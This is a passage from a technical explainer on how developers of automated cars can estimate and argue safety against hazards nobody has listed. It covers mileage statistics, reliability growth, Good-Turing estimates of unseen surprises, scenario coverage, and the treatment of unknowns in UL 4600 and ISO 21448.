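None of these methods is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and the team found no alternative that could fully replace field testing. The car supplier Continental funded the work, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. Continental would presumably prefer to do less test driving, which makes the negative result somewhat more convincing.

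Some reductions in the required distance come only from the choice of statistical method. In a *Bayesian* analysis, the developer starts with a probability distribution for the car's failure rate, the prior, and updates it with the test results. With a flat prior, which gives all rates equal weight, the zero-event distance is the same as before. Engineers often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to rates near zero. This reduces the 95% distance from 300 million to about 192 million kilometres without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including expert knowledge or data from earlier cars. Their caution seems right for unknown hazards, because experts by definition know least about them.

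*Sequential testing* lets the developer evaluate the record as it grows. After each event, the developer compares how probable the record would be for a car at the limit and for a better car, and stops when it is sufficiently more probable for one than for the other. This avoids a complete restart after a single event but does little to shorten the shortest possible test. At 99% confidence, that test could be shorter than the ordinary zero-event distance only if the developer accepted a chance of roughly 92% or more of rejecting a car better than the limit.

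*Extreme value analysis* uses near misses to estimate how often something worse will happen. In studies of everyday driving data, it gave collision rates consistent with accident statistics after much less driving than the ordinary test requires. For emergency braking, engineers can measure how close the system came to an unneeded intervention. The method seems harder to apply to objects that perception misses completely. If a car always brakes in good time for other cars but fails to detect a sofa on the road, its few near misses with cars would not reveal the risk of hitting the sofa at full speed.

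### Harder routes and selected scenarios

Developers can also choose routes where they expect more trouble. To avoid overstating the risk, they have to weight each failure by how common its conditions are in normal driving. The method is called *importance sampling*:

weight = share of normal driving / share of test driving

If rain makes up 5% of normal driving and 50% of the test, a failure in rain has a weight of 0.1 and a failure in dry weather has a weight of 1.9. Adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the test distance gives an estimate of the failure rate in normal driving.

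DNV, a company that assesses technical systems, describes a version of this for simulation in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Software first estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then runs more tests near it while keeping some tests from normal conditions. In two case studies, on adaptive cruise control and a drone, this produced tighter limits on the failure probability than ordinary random sampling. DNV says the result holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed mix of normal conditions is right.

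On real roads, the mix of conditions includes weather, traffic, road shape and much else, and Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied the correction to test drives. The method also shifts mileage towards conditions that someone already suspects. In the rain example, dry weather falls from 95% to 50% of the mileage, so the fleet is about half as likely to encounter an unlisted dry-weather hazard. Testers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off, but this saves less driving.

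Scenario-based testing has a similar limit. The developer estimates how often each listed kind of scenario occurs per hour, simulates the car's response and adds up the expected failures, so the total leaves out any scenario not on the list. One way to compare such tests with mileage is to estimate how many scenarios correspond to a given distance, but this does not determine which scenarios to test. Simulations also usually assume that behaviour changes smoothly between tested values, so that a car that stops for objects 50 and 60 metres away would also stop for one 55 metres away. Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers have shown this assumption does not hold in general. They expect scenario tests to shape the future of safety validation, but they also expect developers to keep relying to some extent on road tests, because checking whether the scenarios cover what cars encounter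 on the road requires driving data.

### When the assumptions fail

The distance formula assumes a constant rate of events, but cars fail more often at night or in heavy rain. This variation alone causes little error if the test contains the same proportions of night and rain as later use, because the total number of events then still follows a Poisson distribution with the average rate.

Events that come in groups are a more serious problem. A badly loaded truck could scatter furniture along a motorway and cause several test cars to fail on the same morning. If hazardous events always come in groups of three and the overall rate is one per 100 million kilometres, the groups are 300 million kilometres apart on average. The event-free distance needed for 95% confidence then triples to 900 million kilometres. For the same reason, 100 cars following one another along a road do not provide 100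 independent samples of what might be lying on it.

The test routes also have to match the roads customers will drive on. Betschinske and colleagues state that developers must justify their choice of routes, since the standard requires sufficient coverage of the relevant scenarios. Leaving out even a small share of normal driving can invalidate the result. Suppose a car has ten times the accepted rate of hazardous events, and 95% of them happen on winter nights, which make up 5% of normal driving. In a test of 300 million kilometres on representative routes, about 30 events would be expected, and the car would almost certainly fail. If the developer did no testing on winter nights, the expected number over the same distance would be 1.6, and the car would pass about one test in five, with the formula still giving 95% confidence.

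Even well-chosen routes can become outdated, because new kinds of vehicle appear and traffic changes during a test that takes years. Customers may also use the car in places where the developer seldom tested it.

The assumption that the software stays the same is probably the hardest to meet. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year needs three years to cover 300 million kilometres. If the developer updates the software every three months, each version covers only 25 million kilometres. If no event occurs in that distance, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one event per 8 million kilometres, and this upper bound is 12 times the limit. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably, so the developer can't simply add together the kilometres driven by different versions.

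A fix after a failed test creates the same difficulty. The developer can keep the kilometres already driven only by assuming that the new version is better, but the fix may cause new failures elsewhere. And if the risk comes from a very large number of rare conditions, removing one of them hardly changes the total.

Developers commonly test software updates by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. If they have validated the replay and changed only the software, they do not need a new test drive for every change during development. If they replace or move a sensor, the old recordings no longer match what the vehicle would register. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into the data new sensors would have produced, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how it works.

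Replay has another weakness when the developer has used the same recordings to improve the car. Suppose the fleet encountered 30 unfamiliar objects, the software missed five, and engineers trained the next version on those five. A perfect result on the old recordings would show only that the new version handles these 30 objects. The developer would have to drive again to collect recordings that played no part in the improvement and test how the new version handles objects new to both the engineers and the software.

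## Can the rate of new surprises show how much remains unseen?

A developer can judge how much its cars have yet to encounter by how often they still meet something new. If test cars every hour run into something nobody planned for, customers probably will too, but that is unlikely if the test cars have gone 100,000 hours without such an event. Koopman based a measure on this reasoning in his blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020).

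A *surprise* is an event that reveals a condition or requirement the developer had not identified. For example, a test car's failure to recognize a fallen sofa is a surprise if the specification omits furniture. If the specification includes furniture and the car ignored the sofa because of a programming error, the failure is an ordinary defect, which the developer should fix but not count as a surprise. Someone therefore has to analyse each incident before counting it. The developer then tracks the number of surprises per hour or mile to see whether it falls.

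The rate of new surprises differs from the rate of *disengagements*, the moments when a safety driver takes over or the system stops driving. A disengagement may involve no surprise if the cause is, for example, a broken sensor cable. Surprises can also occur without a disengagement, as when a car drifts towards a harmless patch of light. Koopman therefore wants companies to investigate near misses and odd behaviour even when nobody is hurt.

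### Reliability growth

The idea comes from *software reliability growth models*, which help programmers decide when to stop testing. Testers run a program, fix each fault that causes a failure, and fit a curve to the gaps between failures, which should lengthen. In a simple version, a program has *N* faults, each of which causes failures at a rate *r* and disappears once someone fixes it. For a car, *r* could be a rate per mile. The chance that a fault stays hidden over a distance *d* is e^(−*r·d*), so the expected failure rate after that distance is

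rate = *N* · *r* · e^(−*r·d*)

Other models assume different curves. No one can tell beforehand which curve will suit a car that learns from data, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends fitting several models to the same vehicle's record and comparing their predictions with what happened next.

Researchers have tried this on the disengagements that companies report to California. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data and improved the forecasts by correcting each model for its past errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) analysed 479 disengagements from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, and expressed reliability growth as a monthly factor. A factor of 0.9 would mean 10% fewer disengagements per mile each month, or 72% fewer after a year.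 The 2026 paper also cites earlier modelling that found reliability growth at some manufacturers.

This is only weak evidence that surprises are becoming rarer. The Waymo study warns that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, and a company could lower the rate by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) also cautions that growth models usually assume reliability approaches 100% as testing continues, which may not hold for AI.

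### The heavy-tail objection

Koopman has the same doubt because dangerous conditions may have a *heavy tail*, meaning a huge number of kinds that are each very rare but together cause a large share of the trouble. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. The version below uses smaller numbers. In both worlds, a car meets one surprise per 1,000 miles, and the developer fixes every kind of surprise it sees.

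| | Short-list world | Heavy-tail world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Kinds fixed after a million miles | 10 | About 995 |
| Surprises that remain | Practically none | One per 1,010 miles |

In the short-list world, each kind turns up about 100 times in a million miles, so the developer almost certainly finds them all. In the heavy-tail world, each kind has just under a 1% chance of turning up at all. The developer makes about 100 times as many fixes there, but 99% of the original rate remains.

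The surprise metric would reveal this problem, because the rate of new surprises would hardly fall. Koopman objects to developing a car by driving, failing and fixing, and to the hope that enough of this will make it safe.

Real roads probably combine the two worlds, which can mislead a developer who relies on a growth curve. Suppose the 10 common kinds exist alongside 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles. Together, these rare kinds cause one surprise per 100,000 miles. In the first 50,000 miles, the developer would probably find nearly all the common kinds and at most one rare kind. A growth curve fitted to those results would predict almost no surprises after 100,000 miles. The actual rate would level off at about one per 100,000 miles, and another 10 million miles of driving and fixing would lower it by only 0.1%. A fleet that drove a million miles a day would still have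 about ten surprises daily.

Fixes can also fail. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that it is hard to show that engineers have found the true cause of a failure, especially when the remedy is to retrain a network. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 press report about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that such repairs are harder in networks trained end to end, which have no separate perception stage for engineers to correct, but says the cause is not yet clear.

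How heavy the tail is remains uncertain. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide. In the later article, he expects the tail to be heavy and doubts that training will overcome it in the foreseeable future. He notes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and still use remote assistants to help cars through unfamiliar situations. A heavy tail could explain this, but so could a shorter list of problems that are hard to fix.

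The argument depends even more on whether 100,000 kinds of surprise need 100,000 fixes. A lidar function that stops the car for any solid object could handle sofas, mattresses and ladders alike. If one such change handled 90% of the kinds in the heavy-tail world, surprises would drop to about one per 10,000 miles, even though the developer had seen fewer than 1% of the kinds. Koopman accepts part of this. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he recommends generalizing from road data to classes of unusual situations, but adds that a car will also need to detect that it is facing a surprise and stay safe.

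### The Good-Turing estimate

A developer can use its log of surprises to estimate how much of the tail it has missed. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War:

*P*(next surprise is of a new kind) ≈ *n*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of surprises in the log and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. If no other entry in the log is of the same kind, an entry would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log. There are *n*₁ such entries, so their share of the log, *n*₁/*n*, estimates how often a surprise is new. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) derives the formula this way.

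After a million miles, the log in either world contains about 1,000 surprises. In the short-list world, each kind appears about 100 times and none appears only once, so the estimate is practically 0, which is right. In the heavy-tail world, about 990 kinds appear once and five appear twice, so the estimate is 0.99, which is also right.

Multiplying the estimate by the rate of surprises, *n/d*, gives the rate of new kinds:

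(*n* / *d*) · (*n*₁ / *n*) = *n*₁ / *d*

The developer can therefore estimate the rate of new kinds by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the distance driven. In the mixed world, a million miles would produce about 1,000 encounters with common kinds and 10 with rare kinds, each probably seen once. The estimate would be 10 new kinds per million miles, or one per 100,000 miles, which is correct. The count includes the rare kinds that the growth curve missed, but with only 10 of them, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the estimate.

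The estimate avoids a difficulty with area 3 of ISO 21448 because it doesn't require knowing how many kinds of surprise remain unseen. It gives the share of surprises that those kinds account for together, so a common kind counts for more than a rare one.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most 5/(*n* − 2), however many kinds there are and however heavy the tail. They also cite a tighter limit of 1/*n* by the statistician Herbert Robbins. Under that limit, the typical error with 1,000 surprises is at most about 3 percentage points. The estimate is easily accurate enough to tell the two worlds apart, but not to prove that a car is safe. If a car meets one surprise per 1,000 miles, an error of that size still amounts to about one new kind per 32,000 miles.

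An estimate of zero needs similar caution. If the short-list world also contained 100 kinds that each occurred once per 100 million miles, the cars would have a 37% chance of meeting none of them in a million miles. As with the zero-event distance test, a developer would have to drive several times 100 million miles to show that new kinds are rarer than one per 100 million miles.

The formula also applies only to the next surprise. A released fleet might drive 100 times as far as the test cars, and the developer might want to know how many new kinds of surprise the fleet will encounter. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that the classical formula for such forecasts becomes unstable when the forecast period is at least as long as the logged period, meaning that small changes in the counts can greatly change the answer.

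The estimate requires independent draws from an unchanging mix, but the mix of reported surprises changes as the developer fixes failures. Once the car has been fixed to brake for a sofa, nobody reports the next one. If the developer logs only surprises that still cause trouble, each kind appears once. In the short-list world, the log then contains 10 entries, all different, and the estimate is 10/10 = 1, although nothing remains to be found. To avoid this error, the developer has to keep logging encounters with each kind, including those the car now handles well.

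Nobody seems to have published a Good-Turing estimate for surprises in automated driving, though the method is spreading in machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to deployed systems and extends it to cover conditions with too few examples to rely on, as well as those missing from the data. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) relates it to the share of all data whose labels are absent from the training data.

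The link to training data suggests a test for unrecognized objects. Suppose people label 10,000 objects from randomly chosen stretches of road, and 30 of the labels occur exactly once. About 0.3% of the objects on such roads would then belong to classes missing from the sample. But developers often select training data for its difficulty, and the estimate would not hold for such data.

### Estimates of scenario coverage

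Researchers have made more use of a related puzzle, the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, as the stickers. They take the frequency of each known type, add an imaginary unseen type with a chosen frequency, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared.

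In one example with 45 known types, the developer needs 46,561 recorded scenarios to be 99% sure of seeing a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios. If the developer has collected 50,000 and found nothing new, it can stop looking for types that common. For a type that makes up one in 100,000, it needs 512,982. The frequencies in this example and in two of the study's three other examples are invented.

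When the unseen type is much rarer than all the known ones, the calculation is almost the same as the zero-event test, with scenarios in place of kilometres. The formula −ln(0.01)/0.0001 gives 46,052, close to the simulated figure. The result limits the frequency of each unseen type, not their combined frequency. A thousand unseen types that each made up one in 100,000 scenarios would together make up 1% of scenarios.

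Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to real traffic that a drone had filmed on German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The team varied the number of categories and calculated how many scenes a developer would need for 95% confidence:

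| Categories | Unseen type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The team trained the network on 9,841 scenes. By the figures for an unseen type of one in 1,000, that is more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of what the developer needs with 128, even though the traffic is the same. The requirement probably jumps because some known categories are very rare. A category with a single scene among the 9,841 would by itself require about 29,500 scenes.

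Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than the method prescribes. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes without a lane change were about equally common, which does not match ordinary motorway driving. The choice of data is a greater limitation for unrecognized objects, because the drone scenes consist only of vehicle positions and speeds. Recording more of them would not reveal an object such as a sofa.

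Other coverage figures are limited in the same way. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) fits a curve to 13,599 pairs of road users' speeds and estimates that the data set is 81.52% complete, but only for combinations of speeds. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) measures how well the data represent known activities such as braking, and leaves the completeness of scenario classes for later work.

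### What counts as one kind?

Like any count of the scenarios in area 3, the Good-Turing estimate and the coupon collector's calculation depend on how finely the developer sorts events. If a log contains one sofa, one mattress and one ladder, the developer could record three kinds seen once or one kind, "solid object in the lane", seen three times. Suppose 60 of 100 surprises are solid objects, all different, and the other 40 belong to kinds seen more than once. The Good-Turing estimate is 0.6 if each object counts as its own kind and 0 if they all count as one kind. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the extreme example of using only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, which makes 100% coverage easy to reach.

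A reasonable rule is to count two surprises as the same kind only if one fix handles both. If the developer adds pictures of sofas to the training data, the mattress remains a separate kind, but if the fix is a lidar check for solid objects, the sofa, mattress and ladder may all belong together. The developer can test the grouping by watching how the car handles later encounters. If it stops for the next mattress but hits a ladder, the kind was too broad.

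### Events and changes that distort the estimate

The log omits surprises that nobody notices, and new kinds are probably the easiest to overlook. In the mixed world, testers who noticed every common surprise but only three of the 10 rare ones would estimate one new kind per 333,000 miles instead of the true one per 100,000. A low surprise rate may therefore mean that a car is mature or that its developer isn't looking carefully enough.

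Surprises that arrive together have a similar effect. Koopman, Kane and Black mention blizzards and Halloween, when many cars in a fleet may encounter the same unusual thing at once. If ten robotaxis fail to recognize people in the same costume on one evening, the costume appears ten times in the log and no longer counts as a kind seen once. The developer should probably record those ten failures as a single encounter.

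The mix of surprises also changes when a company moves into a new area. Hauer and colleagues note that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that software updates and changes on the road may also invalidate earlier experience. The rate of surprises could rise because an update made the car worse or because the roads changed, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

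The rate of new surprises also doesn't measure how severe they are. Suppose two cars each meet a new kind of surprise once per million miles. One mostly brakes for steam and plastic bags, and one in 1,000 of its surprises injures someone. The other mostly fails to brake for solid objects, and one in ten of its surprises injures someone. The second car causes 100 times as many injuries, one per 10 million miles. Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery jackpot, which matters more than all the small prizes but probably won't appear in a sample of a million tickets.

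A developer could keep a separate log for each hazardous behaviour, such as failing to brake for an object at motorway speed, but each log would then contain far fewer events. With 20 events, Robbins's limit allows a typical error of up to 22 percentage points in the estimated share of new kinds.

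## How does UL 4600 treat hazards that nobody has listed?

UL 4600 deals with unlisted hazards through the safety case, in which the developer has to argue that the car is acceptably safe even though its lists of objects and hazards are incomplete. The developer also has to consider long lists of topics that other people have found to matter. An assessor then judges the argument. UL explains that the standard prescribes topics for the safety case but doesn't set pass/fail criteria for safety. It doesn't prescribe a design either, so a developer can leave out lidar if it can argue that its other sensors are good enough.

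The standard leaves the meaning of "safe" partly to the developer. It applies the word to an *item*, which is the vehicle together with anything else its safety relies on, such as a patrol that clears debris from the road. In the definition that Koopman and Widen quote, an item is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", so the developer both sets the criterion for acceptable risk and claims that the item meets it.

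Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, a set of slides from Edge Case Research, sum up a safety case in three questions. For the sofa, a developer might answer them like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What does safe mean? | The car stops for or steers around any solid object in its lane that is higher than 15 cm |
| Why do we think it's safe? | A lidar function reports every such object whatever its class, so braking does not depend on the class list |
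| Where's the data? | Track tests with 40 kinds of object, including furniture, and recordings from the road |

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that safety case arguments are usually *inductive*, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without proving it. It calls an argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Suppose a developer argues that its car reliably detects vehicles, people and animals, and that nothing else is found on motorways. The argument is valid but not sound, because furniture sometimes falls off trucks onto the road. Unlisted hazards often undermine a safety case by making false a premise that nobody thought to check.

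### Clauses and their prompts

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements. Mobility Engineering Technology gives four grades for these elements: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The first edition has 281 pages and includes topics as specific as lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The tyre treads are similar to the black sofa, and an engineer who takes them seriously will probably ask what other dark, low objects could be lying on dark asphalt.

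Clause 8.4.1 of the December 2019 voting draft, which deals with the claim that perception performs acceptably, shows how the requirements work. UL allowed the draft's free release, and its archive entry, UL (2019), describes the vast majority of its content as identical to the first edition. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer has to support the claim about perception with at least the rates of *false negatives* (objects that perception misses) and *false positives* (objects that it reports but that do not exist). The developer may add other relevant metrics, and has to decide which rates are good enough and argue for them.

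The current wording may differ. Koopman writes in the blog post *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* that task groups drafted changes to the content on sensor requirements and object tracking.

### Leaving a topic out

Developers do not have to write about every item in UL 4600. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", and his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that a safety case may omit topics that do not apply to the vehicle. For example, a developer whose car has no radar does not need to discuss how radar reacts to bridges.

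A developer may exclude from the ODD a condition that the car could meet, but the scope clause of UL 4600's third edition (UL, 2023) then requires it to argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow, but the safety case still covers it because snow may fall without warning during a trip. The developer argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough there that the extra risk from occasional stops is acceptable.

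A developer could not exclude fallen furniture in the same way, because the car would have to recognize the sofa to know that it had left its ODD. The developer also could not dismiss the hazard as too rare to matter. With the earlier invented figures of one unrecognized object per million kilometres and one death per 50 collisions, a car that hits all of these objects causes one death per 50 million kilometres. This hazard alone would then cause deaths at 20 times the European Union's indicative rate at motorway speed.

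In UL's other example, the developer excludes unpaved roads by using a map to keep the car off them. The developer must also argue that it will quickly identify paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing. A map can't keep a car away from a sofa that fell off a truck five minutes ago. The duty to justify an exclusion is therefore one of the more useful parts of UL 4600 for unrecognized objects, because it stops developers from simply declaring them out of scope.

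A remote assistant who watches the camera images might also notice the sofa. But UL 4600 does not cover credit for a human who controls or supervises the driving, including a remote operator, so a developer that relied on such a person to spot debris would need another basis for that part of its argument.

### From the hazard log to the training data

The developer has to keep a hazard log but, according to UL's abstract of the first edition, may use any reasonable approach to create the list of hazards. The developer could fill the log with the results of a search under clause 7 of ISO 21448. The wording of the entries matters a good deal, because a general entry can cover objects that nobody has thought of. For example, "the car does not brake for a solid object in its lane" covers a sofa, but "the car does not brake for a tyre in its lane" does not.

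UL 4600 also does not let the developer assume a structured environment by default. Its scope clause includes the first car to enter a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows and randomly placed hay bales in the way. It also includes a fire scene with hoses and falling pieces of burning debris. The car need not handle all of these situations, but if its safety depends on a structured environment, the safety case must specifically rule out operation in unstructured ones. A hay bale is a large, soft, stationary object without lane markings around it, so a developer that analysed the farm field properly would already have done much of the analysis needed for the sofa.

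The perception requirements come closest to covering unrecognized objects. According to a UL news story about the third edition (UL, 2023), the safety case must credibly argue that the car will detect and classify relevant objects within its ODD. Someone has to decide which objects are relevant, and a team that has never thought of furniture will not list it. A class such as "other solid object" would partly solve this problem by giving the planner enough information to brake, though not enough to predict whether the object will move.

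The two error rates in the draft's clause 8.4.1 can be misleading if engineers compare the detector's output only with labelled objects, as in Adee's lidar study. Suppose the test recordings contain 10,000 labelled objects and the detector misses 50, a false negative rate of 0.5%. The recordings also show 20 unlabelled pieces of debris, such as sofas. If the detector misses all 20, its false negative rate is still 0.5%. If it reports all 20, the evaluation counts them as ghost objects because no labels match them, so its false positive rate rises even though it has detected more real objects. The developer could correct this by adding a third figure, the share of all solid objects in the lane that the car detects.

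The scope clause also covers the effects of incomplete or biased data, and it names both training data and test data. Naming both matters because they often have the same gaps. If both sets were labelled under instructions that did not mention furniture, the network would not learn about sofas, and an assessor who asked only for the test results would not discover the problem.

The scope clause also covers change over time, including "changes in object types". A list of object classes that was adequate at release may become inadequate when a new kind of scooter or delivery robot appears. The developer therefore has to argue that the list was good when it was written and explain how it will keep the list up to date.

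### Unknowns in the text and in Koopman's commentary

Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the first edition of UL 4600 mentions unknowns in its treatment of safety cases, autonomy functions, dependability, the vehicle's lifecycle, metrics and assessment. They report that the standard suggests feedback loops to track unknowns, so that the developer learns from them and changes the design as needed. In their reading, neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 expects a developer to identify every unknown, and both focus more on showing that unknowns are rare and that the developer has a way of learning from them.

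Because UL expects design teams to extend the prompt lists, a developer cannot defend itself by pointing out that no prompt mentioned furniture.

Other well-known statements about UL 4600 are commentary. Koopman described the standard to Mobility Engineering Technology as a list of all the "Did you think of that?" things to consider, and slides by Fratrik and Nneji, to which he contributed, call the lists "seeded". These are good descriptions, but Koopman's FAQ states that its answers are unofficial and do not supersede the standard's text, and the same caution applies to these descriptions and to his writing on surprises and heavy tails. That writing explains why an incomplete list is dangerous but does not add a requirement.

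A developer could also use feedback as an excuse to release a car that ignores furniture, promising to fix it after the first report. Wagner and Carlan warn against setting unreasonably low goals at the start on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. Their framework, which they designed to help developers comply with UL 4600, bases the claim that a car is safe enough on trustworthy organizations and processes, a car that is safe by design, and proper handling of hazards that emerge in operation.

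Madala and Do make a criticism that applies to both standards. They argue that people usually read "unknown" as unknown to the engineers, although an object can also be unknown to a particular neural network or to the whole vehicle. In their example, the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera software misses, but the car prioritizes the cameras and ignores the lidar. They call this an *unknown known* because the car has the information but does not use it.

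The remedy depends on who or what lacks the knowledge:

| Case | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| The engineers never thought of sofas, but the car stops for them | Confirm this with tests and add sofas to the log |
| The camera network does not know sofas, but the lidar detects them | Check that the software acts on the lidar detection |
| The lidar detects the sofa, but the software trusts the cameras and ignores it | Change the priority between the sensors |
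| No part of the car detects the sofa | Add training data or another kind of sensor |

A developer that recorded only "sofa: unknown" in its hazard log would miss these differences. It might spend months collecting pictures of furniture, when changing how the software combines sensor data would have helped with mattresses and ladders as well as sofas.

### What the independent assessor can judge

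The second edition of UL 4600 widened the independent assessor's role. Koopman's FAQ, last updated in September 2021, describes the assessor as mainly auditing whether the safety case was complete and whether each claim could be traced to its evidence, while the development team did the substantive technical assessment. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, the assessor now examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case.

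The change could matter for the sofa. An assessor who checked only form might see a claim about debris, an argument and a test report, and conclude that the chain was complete. An assessor who looks at substance should check in the test report which objects the tests used. They might also ask how the developer labelled the recordings, and find that the developer's error rates leave out anything without a class.

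Even a careful assessor judges an argument and does not measure how often the car crashes. Two developers could submit equally convincing cases for their obstacle detection even if one car misses one sofa in 1,000 and the other misses one in 100. The assessor would see the difference only if the developers had run enough tests to show it. The assessor is also as likely as anyone to overlook an object that nobody has thought of, though an outsider with different experience may overlook different things than the developers do. Koopman describes "acceptably safe" as a loss rate that is acceptably low but not zero, and he does not present conformance as a promise that crashes won't happen.

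### The same sofa under both standards

Neither standard obliges a developer to have thought of the sofa. They differ in what the developer has to show about objects missing from its lists:

| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding more objects | Search for triggering conditions, with methods of the developer's choice | Keep a hazard log, consider the prompts and extend them for the ODD |
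| Objects that remain unlisted | Show that the residual risk from unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria | Argue that the risk of the whole item is acceptable despite incomplete data and changing objects |
| Excluding a condition | Restrict the use of the function | Argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk |
| Judging the result | The developer reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release | An independent assessor examines the safety case |

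Suppose a developer has driven 300 million kilometres on representative roads without a hazardous event, but does not know how its car reacts to furniture on the road. Under ISO 21448, this mileage is strong evidence that unknown scenarios, including those involving furniture, cause fewer than one hazardous event per 100 million kilometres. Under UL 4600, the mileage can support the safety case, but the developer still has to explain why it believes that perception detects the relevant objects.

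The second developer has a lidar function that brakes for any solid object, with a clear argument and good track tests, but has driven only a million kilometres. An assessor might accept its safety case under UL 4600. Even if no hazardous event occurred over that distance, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than once per 333,000 kilometres, so under ISO 21448 it would have to rely on other evidence to meet a strict numerical criterion. ISO 21448 is stronger on how much risk remains, and UL 4600 on the reasons for believing that the car can handle hazards nobody has listed.

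Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, call ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and recommend adding UL 4600 and the related specification ISO 5083. The sofa could still be missed, though, if the ISO 21448 analysis leaves out furniture and the UL 4600 safety case simply cites that analysis.

### Do the prompts invite box-ticking?

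A team could go through hundreds of prompts in an afternoon and write "covered by obstacle detection" next to each one that mentions an object. The file would look thorough even though nobody had tested anything. A long list may also make engineers feel that anything missing from it is unimportant. This second effect is probably worse for unrecognized objects, because it discourages engineers from looking for what the list lacks.

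Supporters of UL 4600 argue that people keep forgetting the same things. Koopman points to a medical-device standard for infusion pumps, which helps ensure that manufacturers do not overlook a list of possible hazards. Similarly, a new company using UL 4600 does not have to discover for itself that black tyre treads are hard to see on new asphalt. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, had joined the panel that voted on the first edition. He told Mobility Engineering Technology that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it, but that it forces a company to structure its safety argument honestly. He also warned against the appeal of getting "some stamp". These supporters all helped to produce the standard, and several are associated with Edge Case Research, which advises developers on safety cases, so their confidence in it is not surprising.

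The lists in UL 4600 can cover a hazard before an accident exposes it, but a prompt helps only if a developer uses it and follows it through to the design. The third edition, published in March 2023, added requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident. In October 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian. The lists also become outdated, because the third edition is still the latest and cannot contain what robotaxi fleets have revealed since its publication, unless developers add it themselves.

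No published study seems to compare teams that used the prompts with teams that did not. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving two groups of engineers the same vehicle description, letting only one group use UL 4600, and counting how many conditions from a hidden set of real incidents each group identified. Until then, it is reasonable to expect the prompts to help most with hazards that are new to the developer but familiar to others, like the sofa, and hardly at all with hazards that are new to everyone.

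An assessor can make box-ticking harder by choosing a few prompts at random and checking the evidence for each. For the tyre treads, this would mean asking for recordings of dark objects on dark asphalt, the distance at which the car detected each object, and the developer's reason for believing that the result also holds for untested objects.

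## How do the standards use what goes wrong on the road?

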